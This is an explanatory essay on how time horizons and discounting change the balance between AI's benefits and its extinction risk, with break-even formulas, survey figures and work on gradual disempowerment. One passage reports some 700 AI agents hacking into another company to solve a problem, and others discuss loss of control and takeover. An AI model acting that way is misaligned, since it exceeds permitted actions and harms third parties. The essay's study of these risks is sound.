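# AI risks and benefits over longer time horizons, and the effect of time preference

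## What is being weighed, and over what span of time

In debates about AI risk, advanced artificial intelligence usually means systems that could do nearly all human work, including scientific research, better and more cheaply than people. Many of those building towards such systems expect them to make humanity far richer and healthier, but some of the same people think the systems might kill everyone. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the odds, the size of the benefits, and how much of the future one counts, since the gains from success and the loss from extinction both grow as one counts further ahead.

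Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the deployment of advanced AI now, and three people advise it. A budget minister counts only what happens in the next ten years. A forty-year-old nurse counts the forty more years she expects to live. The trustee of a charitable fund counts all later generations, for as long as humanity might last. They could agree on every fact about the technology and still give different advice. Sometimes the minister is the keenest to deploy and the trustee the most wary, but it can be seriously wrong to assume that caution grows with the span counted.

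### The claimed benefits and harms

The most familiar claimed benefit is wealth. New ideas have driven the growth of the past few centuries, and a company could run a million copies of an AI that produces them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes an optimistic forecast of 10% growth a year, at which incomes would rise more than 50-fold in 40 years, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. American output per head only doubled in the past 40. (Jones has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic, an AI developer, as the newsletter Platypus Economics discloses.)

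Medical gains may matter more to the nurse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters what rapid AI progress might bring. Their answers, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, include a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate.

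People also hope that AI will protect humanity from other dangers, for instance by designing vaccines early in a pandemic. How much this could help depends on how much danger comes from sources other than AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. By these estimates, other dangers make up a smaller share of the risk when AI advances faster.

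The harms include misuse and loss of control, either of which could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. Platypus Economics gives the examples of an attacker who shuts down a power grid and one who designs a dangerous pathogen with an AI's help. Loss of control doesn't require malicious intent, because an AI pursuing a goal that people gave it may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach it. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites a case from the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem.

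### Current estimates of the risk

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, the L.A. Times reported in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance at about 50%, with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

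The broadest survey is by the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results in Portfolio, gives a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% in 2023. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, but only about a tenth of those invited replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found researchers to invite.

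Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are far less worried. They were asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within about five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares their median answers with those of four leading AI models, which now forecast the same kind of event continuously.

| By the end of | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, no condition | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | Four AI models, median |
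|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

These numbers differ from the AI Impacts median partly because of wording, since humanity could lose power permanently without a tenth of it dying. Wording cannot explain the gap with Hubinger, who disagrees with the panel's experts about what is likely to happen. They give a 2% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, while he gives extinction, a more extreme outcome, more than 10% by about 2036.

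Worry about an AI catastrophe becomes common when the threshold for catastrophe is low enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in a late 2025 study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or only $100 billion in losses, so the minister should care about the figure, but it is little use as an estimate of extinction risk.

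Such numbers may be unreliable. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities are not based on any validated model or method, so they may be no more than guesses. One of the essay's two writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and thinks it valuable, so the objection is to extinction forecasts in particular.

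*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question, but those answers are not independent of one another, so their agreement does not settle how large the risk is. Small AI disasters are a better source of evidence, because we can observe them and, as Harford suggests, may learn something from them about large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that in July 2026 an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark, but skill on questions that can resolve soon is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction by 2100. The estimates probably show that the risk is not negligible, but they do not establish its size to within a factor of ten.

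### Three meanings of "time horizon"

Strictly, a time horizon is how far into the future someone counts consequences when comparing risks and benefits. The minister's is ten years, the nurse's is forty, and the trustee's has no fixed limit. But people also use the term for how long a danger lasts, or for the date when they expect an event. Portfolio uses it in this last sense. In 2016, researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, the even-odds date had moved to 2042, and the article describes the horizon as shrinking from 45 years to 18.

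These spans are independent of one another. The trustee may count a million years while believing that the dangerous period will last five. An expected date can also fall after someone stops counting. If the machines arrive in 2042, the minister, who stops counting in 2036, counts neither their benefits nor their harms, while the nurse counts both. But when asked about automating every occupation, the same researchers gave 2098, which is too late for her as well. AI Impacts does not know why the two answers are 56 years apart.

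How long a danger lasts matters because risks come in two forms. A one-time risk, written p, which some writers call transition risk, is a chance of catastrophe that people run once, when they deploy advanced AI. It is like the risk of surgery, which is over once the patient wakes up. A continuing risk, written h, which some writers call state risk, is a chance of catastrophe that people run every year for as long as some condition lasts, like the risk of living on the slope of a volcano. Platypus Economics works through a continuing risk of 1% a year, which comes to about one chance in three over 40 years. Over the minister's ten years, it comes to just under 10%.

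The forecasts in the table seem to combine a temporary period of higher risk with a lower risk that persists afterwards. Spread evenly within each period, the AI models' figures imply a risk of roughly 0.1% a year up to 2030, 0.3% a year from then to 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century.

### How to value an uncertain future

Economists compare a gamble with a sure thing using expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the nurse has 40 years left to live, and an operation would give her 50 but has a 10% chance of killing her. The operation's expected value is 0.9 × 50 = 45 years, which is more than 40. She may still refuse if she dislikes gambling with her life, which this calculation doesn't take into account.

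The sum gives a year in old age the same weight as a year now, which not everyone would accept. Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which someone gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. A headache in a hundred years will hurt as much as one today, but someone with a ρ of 1% gives it about 37% of the weight. A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government or planner reduces the value of future consumption for all reasons together, including pure time preference and the likelihood that later people will be richer. A planner with no pure time preference might still value $100 for her wealthy grandchildren below $100 for a poor family now, because the money would benefit the grandchildren much less. Their wealth is a reason to give less weight to their extra consumption but not to their survival, so a discount rate suitable for evaluating roads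 and dams may not be suitable for evaluating extinction risk.

The total also depends on whose welfare is counted. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who will exist only if humanity survives. If humanity died out in 2040, the person-affecting loss would be the remaining years of the people alive then whose interests that view counts. The impersonal loss would also include the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

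The person-affecting view therefore tends to limit the time horizon, because hardly anyone now alive will be left in a bit over a century unless AI greatly lengthens lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to deploy AI concentrates on existing people, and much of its analysis depends on whether AI could lengthen their lives that much.

### The break-even risk

Let V0 be the value of the future without advanced AI and V1 its value if deployment succeeds, each added up over the chosen horizon, with whatever discounting one thinks right. Give extinction a value of zero. Then:

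1. Not deploying is worth V0.
2. Deploying is worth (1 − p) × V1 + p × 0, which is (1 − p)V1.
3. Deploying pays when (1 − p)V1 > V0, that is, when p < 1 − V0/V1.

The break-even risk is therefore p* = 1 − V0/V1, the one-time probability of extinction above which deployment lowers expected value. Jones, who uses his growth models to calculate V0 and V1, calls it the existential risk cutoff. It depends only on the ratio of the two values, so p* is 50% if success doubles the value of the future and about 9% if success raises it by a tenth.

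Giving catastrophe a value of zero is an assumption. A catastrophe that caused great suffering before extinction might have negative value, while one that left people alive but powerless might keep some value. The AI Impacts question groups the second kind with extinction. If catastrophe has value X, the formula becomes p* = (V1 − V0)/(V1 − X). With V0 at 40 and V1 at 50, the break-even risk is 20% when X is zero, 17% when X is −10 and 33% when X is 20.

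If AI would make the next ten years 5% better, the minister's break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.05, or 4.8%. If the nurse counts only years of life and would receive the full ten-year gain in life expectancy that the panel forecast, her break-even risk is 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

Even with the horizon fixed, the trustee's answer depends on what happens if the government refuses. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, and advanced AI would double the value of each. If refusing means never having AI, V1 is twice V0 and she should accept a risk of up to 50%, more than either of the others. If refusing only means that the same AI arrives safely 50 years later, deploying now gains the equivalent of 50 years without AI, out of a future worth two million such years. Her break-even risk then falls to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

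The disagreement over p matters at some of these thresholds but not others. At 4.8%, the minister would deploy if he accepted the panel's figures and refuse if he believed Hubinger. A trustee whose threshold is one in 40,000 would refuse either way, because hardly anyone who takes the danger seriously puts it that low. But none of the forecasts is quite the p in the formula. They give the chance of a disaster by some date, whether or not anyone deploys advanced AI before then, while the decision depends on how much deployment adds to that chance. The closest measure in the Forecasting Research Institute survey is the difference between its forecasts for slow and rapid progress, 2% and 10% by 2100, but these are for a disaster that could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive.

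## How risk and benefit build up as the horizon lengthens

The trustee's two break-even risks, one in two and one in 40,000, both assumed a horizon of a million years. When the horizon changes, the break-even risk can fall, stay level or rise. Since 1 − V0/V1 equals (V1 − V0)/V1, the break-even risk is the share of a successful future that people would miss by not deploying. Counting more years makes the successful future larger, but the missed part does not always grow in proportion.

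### Three cases

Suppose each year of life is worth 1 without advanced AI and 2 with it, and a distant year counts as much as this one.

Suppose the AI would come anyway, ten years later and without risk. Deploying it now gains an extra 1 in each of the next ten years and nothing after that, so waiting forgoes a total of 10 over any horizon of ten years or more. Over 20 years a successful future is worth 40, so the break-even risk is 10/40, or 25%. It drops to 10% over 50 years and to 0.5% over 1,000.

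If AI would never come otherwise, every extra year adds 2 to the successful future and 1 to the missed part, so the break-even risk is 50% at every horizon.

The break-even risk rises with the horizon if the gain from AI keeps growing. Suppose life with AI is worth 2 a year at first and improves by 0.1 every year, while life without AI stays at 1. Over the next 20 years, the average year with AI is worth 3, so success is worth 60 in total, compared with 20 without AI, and the break-even risk is 67%. Over 1,000 years, the average year with AI is worth 52, and the break-even risk is 98%.

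| If people don't deploy AI now | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It comes ten years later; constant gain | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0.5% |
| It never comes; constant gain | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It never comes; growing gain | 60% | 67% | 78% | 98% |
| It comes ten years later; growing gain | 60% | 42% | 24% | 1.9% |

In the bottom row, the gain grows and the AI would come anyway. Waiting leaves people permanently ten years behind, so they miss another 1 unit of benefit every year, but a successful year is soon worth far more than that. The break-even risk therefore falls again, though more slowly than with a constant gain. At long horizons, whether the AI would come anyway matters more than whether its benefits keep growing.

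The 98% figure also holds only if welfare improves for ever. If welfare levelled off at 4, the break-even risk over 1,000 years would be 75%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. It finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion who can't reduce the extinction risk to zero may prefer not to develop the technology at all. The result reverses only if welfare has no upper limit.

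### Now or later, and now or never

People who disagree about whether to hurry often have different rows of that table in mind. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching now and never launching, which few governments are likely to face. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which gives a break-even risk of 97%. He then says that the real decision may be about timing, and in his models of that decision a delay of some years is often best when the initial risk is high.

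Even the strictest opponents of AI may not want to ban it for ever. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a ban with no time limit but seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

However, a delay has the same effect as a permanent ban for anyone who doesn't outlive it. If the government holds AI back for 50 years, the nurse, who counts 40 years, gets none of the benefit. Her break-even risk in the constant-gain example is 50%, as it would be under a permanent ban. For a trustee who counts 1,000 years, the same policy gives up 50 out of a possible 2,000, so the trustee's break-even risk is 2.5%. They agree about what the policy does but disagree about whether it amounts to a ban. Barnett (2026) takes the nurse's side in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, justifying acceleration largely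 by what faster medical progress and greater prosperity would do for the billions of people alive today.

The standard argument on the trustee's side is that whether humanity reaches a good future matters far more than when. *Speeding up development* describes how the philosopher Nick Beckstead, in 2013, separated actions that speed up development from those that change its trajectory, such as reducing extinction risk. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a way to compare the two. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, treats the area under it as the value of the future, and measures an action by the area it adds or removes. Extinction removes all the area after the date it happens. Speeding up development by ten years adds only the area between the original curve and the same curve moved ten years earlier.

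*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that the argument carries over from asteroids to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would also prevent any later civilization, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might conceivably build one. People disagree about whether that civilization should count for anything, but even if it did, the break-even risk in the later-anyway case would still be low. If it were worth half as much as a successful human future, the break-even risk over 1,000 years would be 1% instead of 0.5%.

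Two other corrections are much larger. The calculation has so far assumed that the later AI is safe, which is optimistic. If it carried a 5% risk of its own, the break-even risk for deploying now would be 27.5% over 20 years, 14% over 50 and about 5.5% over 1,000. As the horizon lengthens, the break-even risk approaches the later AI's risk. A trustee should therefore care mostly about whether waiting makes AI safer, and if it doesn't, she has no reason to wait.

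A delay might also become permanent. If there is a 10% chance that a government that refuses now will refuse forever, the break-even risk over 1,000 years is again about 5.5%, eleven times the figure for a delay that is sure to end. If AI would double the value of every year, a permanent ban would deprive the trustee of half the value of a successful future, so even a small chance of one matters a great deal to her. The nurse is less sensitive to this because a ten-year delay is already a substantial loss over her forty years. The same 10% chance raises her break-even risk only from 12.5% to about 16%.

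An early arrival of AI could be bad even if it were perfectly safe. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that the value of bringing progress forward depends on whether this also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose people would otherwise live ten more years without AI and then 990 with it, before dying out from some danger that arises at that stage of development. Deploying AI now would skip the first ten years. Humanity would still get 990 years with AI, worth 1,980, but would lose the ten ordinary years before them. Nobody knows whether humanity's end depends on the date or on its stage of development, so Ord thinks the usual case for faster progress is weaker than it looks. But this argument applies only to someone whose horizon extends past humanity's end, so the nurse would still gain from having AI during those ten years.

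### A risk that recurs every year

In all these examples, the danger from AI ends once people have deployed it. If the danger recurs every year, a long enough horizon can reverse the conclusion even if the baseline stays the same.

Suppose that AI doubles the value of each year but brings a continuing risk h, and that life without AI carries no such risk. The chance that humanity is still alive after t years is e^(−ht), so year t has an expected value of 2e^(−ht). Adding up the years to the horizon H gives 2(1 − e^(−hH))/h, against H without AI. With h at 1% a year, the totals are:

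| Horizon | With AI | Without AI | Further one-time risk that would be acceptable at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19 | 10 | 47% |
| 40 years | 66 | 40 | 39% |
| 100 years | 126 | 100 | 21% |
| 159 years | 159 | 159 | none |
| 500 years | 199 | 500 | none |

The risk overtakes the benefit when H is about 1.59/h, which is some 160 years at a risk of 1% a year and 800 years at 0.2%. The minister and the nurse both have higher totals with AI, and the continuing risk reduces those totals only modestly. The trustee's total is much lower with AI, because it can never exceed 200 however many years she counts.

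At a 1% annual risk of extinction, humanity has an even chance of surviving 69 years. After that, each year with AI has a lower expected value than a year without it, but the surplus from the early decades keeps the total with AI higher for another 90 years. People who lived through those early decades might see nothing wrong, since life was twice as good as before in every year they survived.

The four AI models' forecasts for the second half of this century imply a disaster risk of about 0.14% a year. If that rate continued forever and every such disaster caused extinction, the crossing would come after roughly 1,140 years. But not every such disaster would cause extinction, so the true crossing would come later.

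A bigger benefit delays the point where the totals cross but doesn't prevent it. If AI made each year ten times as good, with a risk of 1% a year, the totals would meet after about 1,000 years. If welfare rose by 0.1 a year, they would meet after about 1,200. To prevent the crossing, welfare would have to keep growing each year by a percentage at least as high as the risk.

Deployment is better at every horizon if the danger ends soon enough. Suppose the risk of 1% a year lasts for 30 years and then stops. The chance that it kills humanity is 26%, so every later year has an expected value of 2 × 0.74, or 1.48, which is still more than the 1 expected without deployment. The danger eventually outweighs the doubled value of life only if it lasts longer than the same 69 years. For the trustee, how long the danger lasts can therefore matter more than how large it is in any one year.

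### AI dangers that last or grow

Some dangers that look like one-time risks may persist for a long time. Growiec and Prettner allow for extinction immediately after an AI takeover, but also much later, if a risk that had been growing unnoticed happens to materialize or a misaligned AI gains a new capability. Ten good years would therefore not prove that the deployment had succeeded.

Other dangers might build up without any takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, which strike abruptly, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have degraded public debate, and governments watch everyone. Then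 an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Because the earlier harms have weakened society, markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In Kasirzadeh's account the danger grows, so a constant yearly risk is a poor model of it. A steady risk of 1% a year leaves humanity a 37% chance of surviving 100 years. So does a risk that starts at zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points a year, reaching 2% after a century. But the chance of extinction within the first ten years is almost 10% under the steady risk and only 1% under the rising one. If AI doubles the value of life, the rising risk overtakes the benefit at about 175 years, not much later than the steady one does. The minister could approve a technology with almost the same long-run danger because hardly any of that danger falls within his ten years.

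Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not show that the survivors couldn't rebuild. Whether they could hardly matters to the minister, but it matters to the trustee because it determines whether the loss is limited to a bad century or extends to the whole future.

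*Gradual disempowerment* is a related idea with a different mechanism. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI replaces human workers, this need weakens:

1. Firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI.
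2. Wages dry up, and with them most people's power as consumers.
3. States that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the earlier steps harder to undo.

This kind of risk doesn't require any AI to rebel. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, likewise traces it to many interacting systems. One such pathway in the paper ends with people who have lost their jobs and can't afford what they need to survive.

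Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that affect the calculation very differently. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Suppose a year of life is worth 2 for 40 years and 0.5 for ever after, compared with 1 without AI. The nurse gets 80 instead of 40, but past a horizon of 120 years people would have been better off without AI. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes. If life settles at 1.5 instead of 0.5, people are better off with AI at every horizon. They lose only in comparison with a future in which they had kept control and gone on living at 2. The paper calls this loss enormous, but it is more a reason to manage AI differently than to do without it.

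*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Experts disagree about how likely that is. On a panel at RAND, an American policy research organization, Benjamin Boudreaux compared AI to climate change, a slow-moving catastrophe that could wear away the institutions people need for a meaningful life. His colleague Jonathan Welburn feared extreme concentration of wealth and power but expected it to be temporary, even if the harm lasted for generations. As the horizon lengthens, the harm Boudreaux described counts for more, while the harm Welburn described counts for relatively less because a temporary harm makes up a shrinking share of the total.

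The most direct objection to both accounts is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, regulation and refusal. With that feedback included, AI's path might branch or reverse. His criticism of the drift towards disaster in these scenarios is fair but overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and argues that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage mounts. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that each institution people might use to resist would also be under pressure. They and Jedlička disagree about whether people would resist while they still had the power to succeed. Jedlička's own alternative would not reassure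 the minister either, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

There is little direct evidence on any of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found some users treating the AI as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, the share of conversations with the potential to disempower the user rose over time. The study does not establish why, and people who send feedback may differ from other users. It also concerns individuals' beliefs and choices. A person can rely too much on a chatbot in a country whose elections still work, so the study provides little evidence about whether humanity as a whole is losing control.

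### Dangers that AI could remove

The crossing point of 1.59/h excludes the risks people would face without AI. Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help countries coordinate, and he expects the danger from other new technologies to grow if people forgo superintelligence.

Let b be the yearly background risk without AI, and h the total yearly risk with AI, from all sources. As the horizon lengthens, the expected value of a world without AI levels off at 1/b, and that of a world with AI, where lives are twice as good, levels off at 2/h. If h is less than twice b, the world with AI stays ahead at every horizon. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, people could therefore accept a total risk of up to 0.4% in exchange for the better lives. If AI raised the total to 1%, the world without AI would overtake after about 220 years, instead of the 160 years it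 would take with no background risk. If AI lowered the total risk below b, its advantage would keep growing with the horizon.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that postponing superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Delay therefore tends to reduce total risk when AI is the largest part of it, and to increase total risk when other dangers are larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect most of the risk to come from AI if progress is rapid. By McAleese's reasoning, that would favour delay, but only if the extra time made AI safer.

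Some people argue that humanity need only solve alignment, since an aligned superintelligence could then deal with every later problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this as an objection to its call for wider preparation. The argument doesn't cover problems that people must settle before such a system exists, or decisions they can't reverse. It also doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it.

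### When the costs come first

In most of these examples AI looks best to people who don't look far ahead, but the opposite can happen. Firms often have to retrain staff and reorganize their work before a new technology pays off, and Growiec and Prettner cite research on a "J-curve" in which productivity stagnates or falls during the transition. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 without AI, 0.8 for the first five years after deployment, and 2 from then on, and that the only alternative to deploying AI now is never having it. A politician who counts only the four years left in office should refuse AI even if it is perfectly safe. The break-even risk is zero at a horizon of six years, 29% at ten, and 41% at twenty, and it approaches 50% as the horizon lengthens.

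A harsher transition would deter the nurse too. If two generations lived at 0.5 for 60 years before conditions improved to 2, the benefits would not make up for the losses until year 90. This is close to Welburn's worry, and it reverses the usual roles, because the trustee wants to go ahead while the people alive today would bear the losses for benefits that mostly go to others.

### What people expect over two years and ten

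Surveys could in principle show whether people think AI's dangers grow over longer time horizons. The best-known comparison is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (January 2026). The Forum asked over 1,300 respondents to estimate the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise in rank of any risk.

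| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |

Respondents were also gloomier about technology in general over ten years than over two. About 32% expected a calm or stable technological outlook over two years, while 18% expected one over ten. But they were gloomier about nearly everything over ten years, so only part of the change is specific to technology.

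AI's rise from 30th to fifth doesn't show how much its severity score increased, because ranks don't measure the distance between risks, and a risk can climb when others drop. Geoeconomic confrontation, for example, dropped 18 places. Biodiversity loss had the sharpest increase in severity score, though it climbed 24 places to AI's 25. AI's rank also depends on the question asked. When respondents chose the single top risk for 2026, AI came eighth, with only 4% of the votes, even though it was 30th for severity over two years. The Forum also suggests that respondents may have counted some harms from AI under other headings, such as misinformation or armed conflict.

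The World Economic Forum's other explanation for the low two-year rank is that AI's dangers still seem distant. If so, the climb in rank may mostly reflect when people expect powerful AI to arrive, and would be little evidence of whether its dangers keep growing afterwards. The Forum asked only for "the likely impact (severity)" of each risk, and did not ask for a separate estimate of its probability or about AI's benefits. Someone who thought AI would probably be wonderful but might be disastrous could give it the same rank as a committed opponent would. The ranking therefore can't show whether respondents think risks outgrow benefits, or at what level of risk they would stop.

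Forecasts of probability avoid some of these problems, but they can rise with later dates even when the danger isn't growing. The Forecasting Research Institute's probabilities rise with each later date because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100. Only the yearly rate within each period shows whether the danger is growing. The institute also asks a separate question about health and wealth, but the answers are in different units from a probability of disaster, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

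The survey behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which is more than a decade old, used a better format for weighing risks against benefits. Experts assumed that machines would one day match people at most jobs, and then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from positive to negative. This puts good and bad outcomes on one scale, but covers only the long run. Answers to a separate question show how much the horizon could matter. The median expert gave a 10% chance that machines far better than people at most professions would follow within two years, and a 75% chance within 30. Someone who considered only those first two years would probably leave out both the greatest benefits and the worst dangers.

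## How discount rates are set and what they do to distant losses

The calculations above gave every year full weight up to a cutoff and none after it. Governments more often give each year slightly less weight than the one before. At the UK Treasury's standard rate of 3.5%, £100 of benefit in 30 years counts for £36 now. If the rate stays constant, a loss 100 years away keeps about 90% of its weight at a rate of 0.1%, 23% at 1.5%, 14% at 2% and 3% at 3.5%. At 7%, one of the rates that American agencies use, the loss keeps 0.1% of its weight, so preventing £1 million of damage today is worth as much as preventing almost £870 million a century from now.

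### The Ramsey rule

Many official rates come from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who worked on national saving in the 1920s:

discount rate = ρ + γg

Besides pure time preference, ρ, the discount rate includes γg, which allows for people growing richer. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and γ, the curvature of utility, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With γ at 1, an extra £100 does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and with γ at 2, it does a quarter as much. If consumption grows at 2% a year, people are twice as rich after 35 years, so a planner with γ at 1 and no pure time preference would still give an extra pound in 35 years half the weight of a pound now.

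HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets pure time preference at 0.5%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, which gives a rate of 2.5%. It then adds 1% for catastrophic risk, which isn't part of the basic rule, to reach 3.5%. Small changes to these inputs have large effects over a century. The guidance cites one study that estimates γ at 1.5, which would raise the rate to 4.5% and cut the weight of a loss 100 years away from about 3% to about 1%.

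### Lives and extinction

When a project affects health or life, the Treasury leaves out the part of the discount rate that reflects economic growth, which lowers the rate from 3.5% to 1.5%. It does this because growing wealth is no reason to give people's survival less weight. The same reasoning applies to extinction, which takes away all of people's welfare and not just a little of their income.

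The function u(c) is the yearly welfare of someone with consumption c, and u′(c) is the welfare that one more pound would add.

1. In money, a year of that person's life is worth u(c)/u′(c). The less each pound adds, the more pounds it takes to match a year of life.
2. The Ramsey rule gives a pound in year t a weight of e^(−ρt) × u′(c)/u′(c0), where c0 is consumption today.
3. In the product of the two, u′(c) cancels, which leaves e^(−ρt) × u(c)/u′(c0).

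Economic growth makes each future pound count for less, but it also raises the value of a year of life in pounds. These effects cancel, so only pure time preference reduces the weight given to a future year of life.

The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom reviewed the UK discount rate for the Treasury. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), they recommend scrapping the separate health rate and converting health into money each year before discounting. If the money value of health rises by 2% a year and the planner discounts it at 3.5%, the result is almost the same as discounting health itself at 1.5%.

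Forgetting this causes a moderate error with ordinary growth, but an enormous one with the growth that some people expect from AI. If consumption grew at 10% a year, the Treasury's other figures would give a discount rate of 11.5%, and £1 million of damage in 100 years would count for about £19 today. That value is defensible for a flooded road, since people would by then be almost 14,000 times as rich and could easily replace it. But applying the same rate to extinction would mean that the better the lost future would have been, the less its loss mattered. If we discount only by the 0.5% for pure time preference, a year of life a century away keeps 61% of its weight, whether the economy grows at 2% or 10%.

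A planner comparing the wealth AI might create with the danger it might pose has to deal with both kinds of effect. The simplest method is to convert everything into welfare first, then discount all of it at ρ. For the largest and longest projects, including "transformational" ones, Freeman and Groom similarly recommend an explicit welfare analysis, because a schedule of discount rates is designed for changes that are small compared with the whole economy.

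### The rates in use

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of about 1.4%, based on a ρ of 0.1%, growth of 1.3% and a γ of 1. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied with a rate of about 5.5%, based on a ρ of 1.5%, growth of 2% and a γ of 2. Damage a century from now counts 25% as much as the same damage today at Stern's rate, and 0.5% as much at Nordhaus's. This fifty-fold difference explains much of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions.

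The gap is much smaller for extinction, at least over a century. Without the growth part, Stern's rate is 0.1% and Nordhaus's is 1.5%, so a loss a century away keeps 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and 23% at Nordhaus's. Over a thousand years the gap is far larger than it was for climate damage, because the loss keeps 37% of its weight at Stern's rate and less than a millionth at Nordhaus's.

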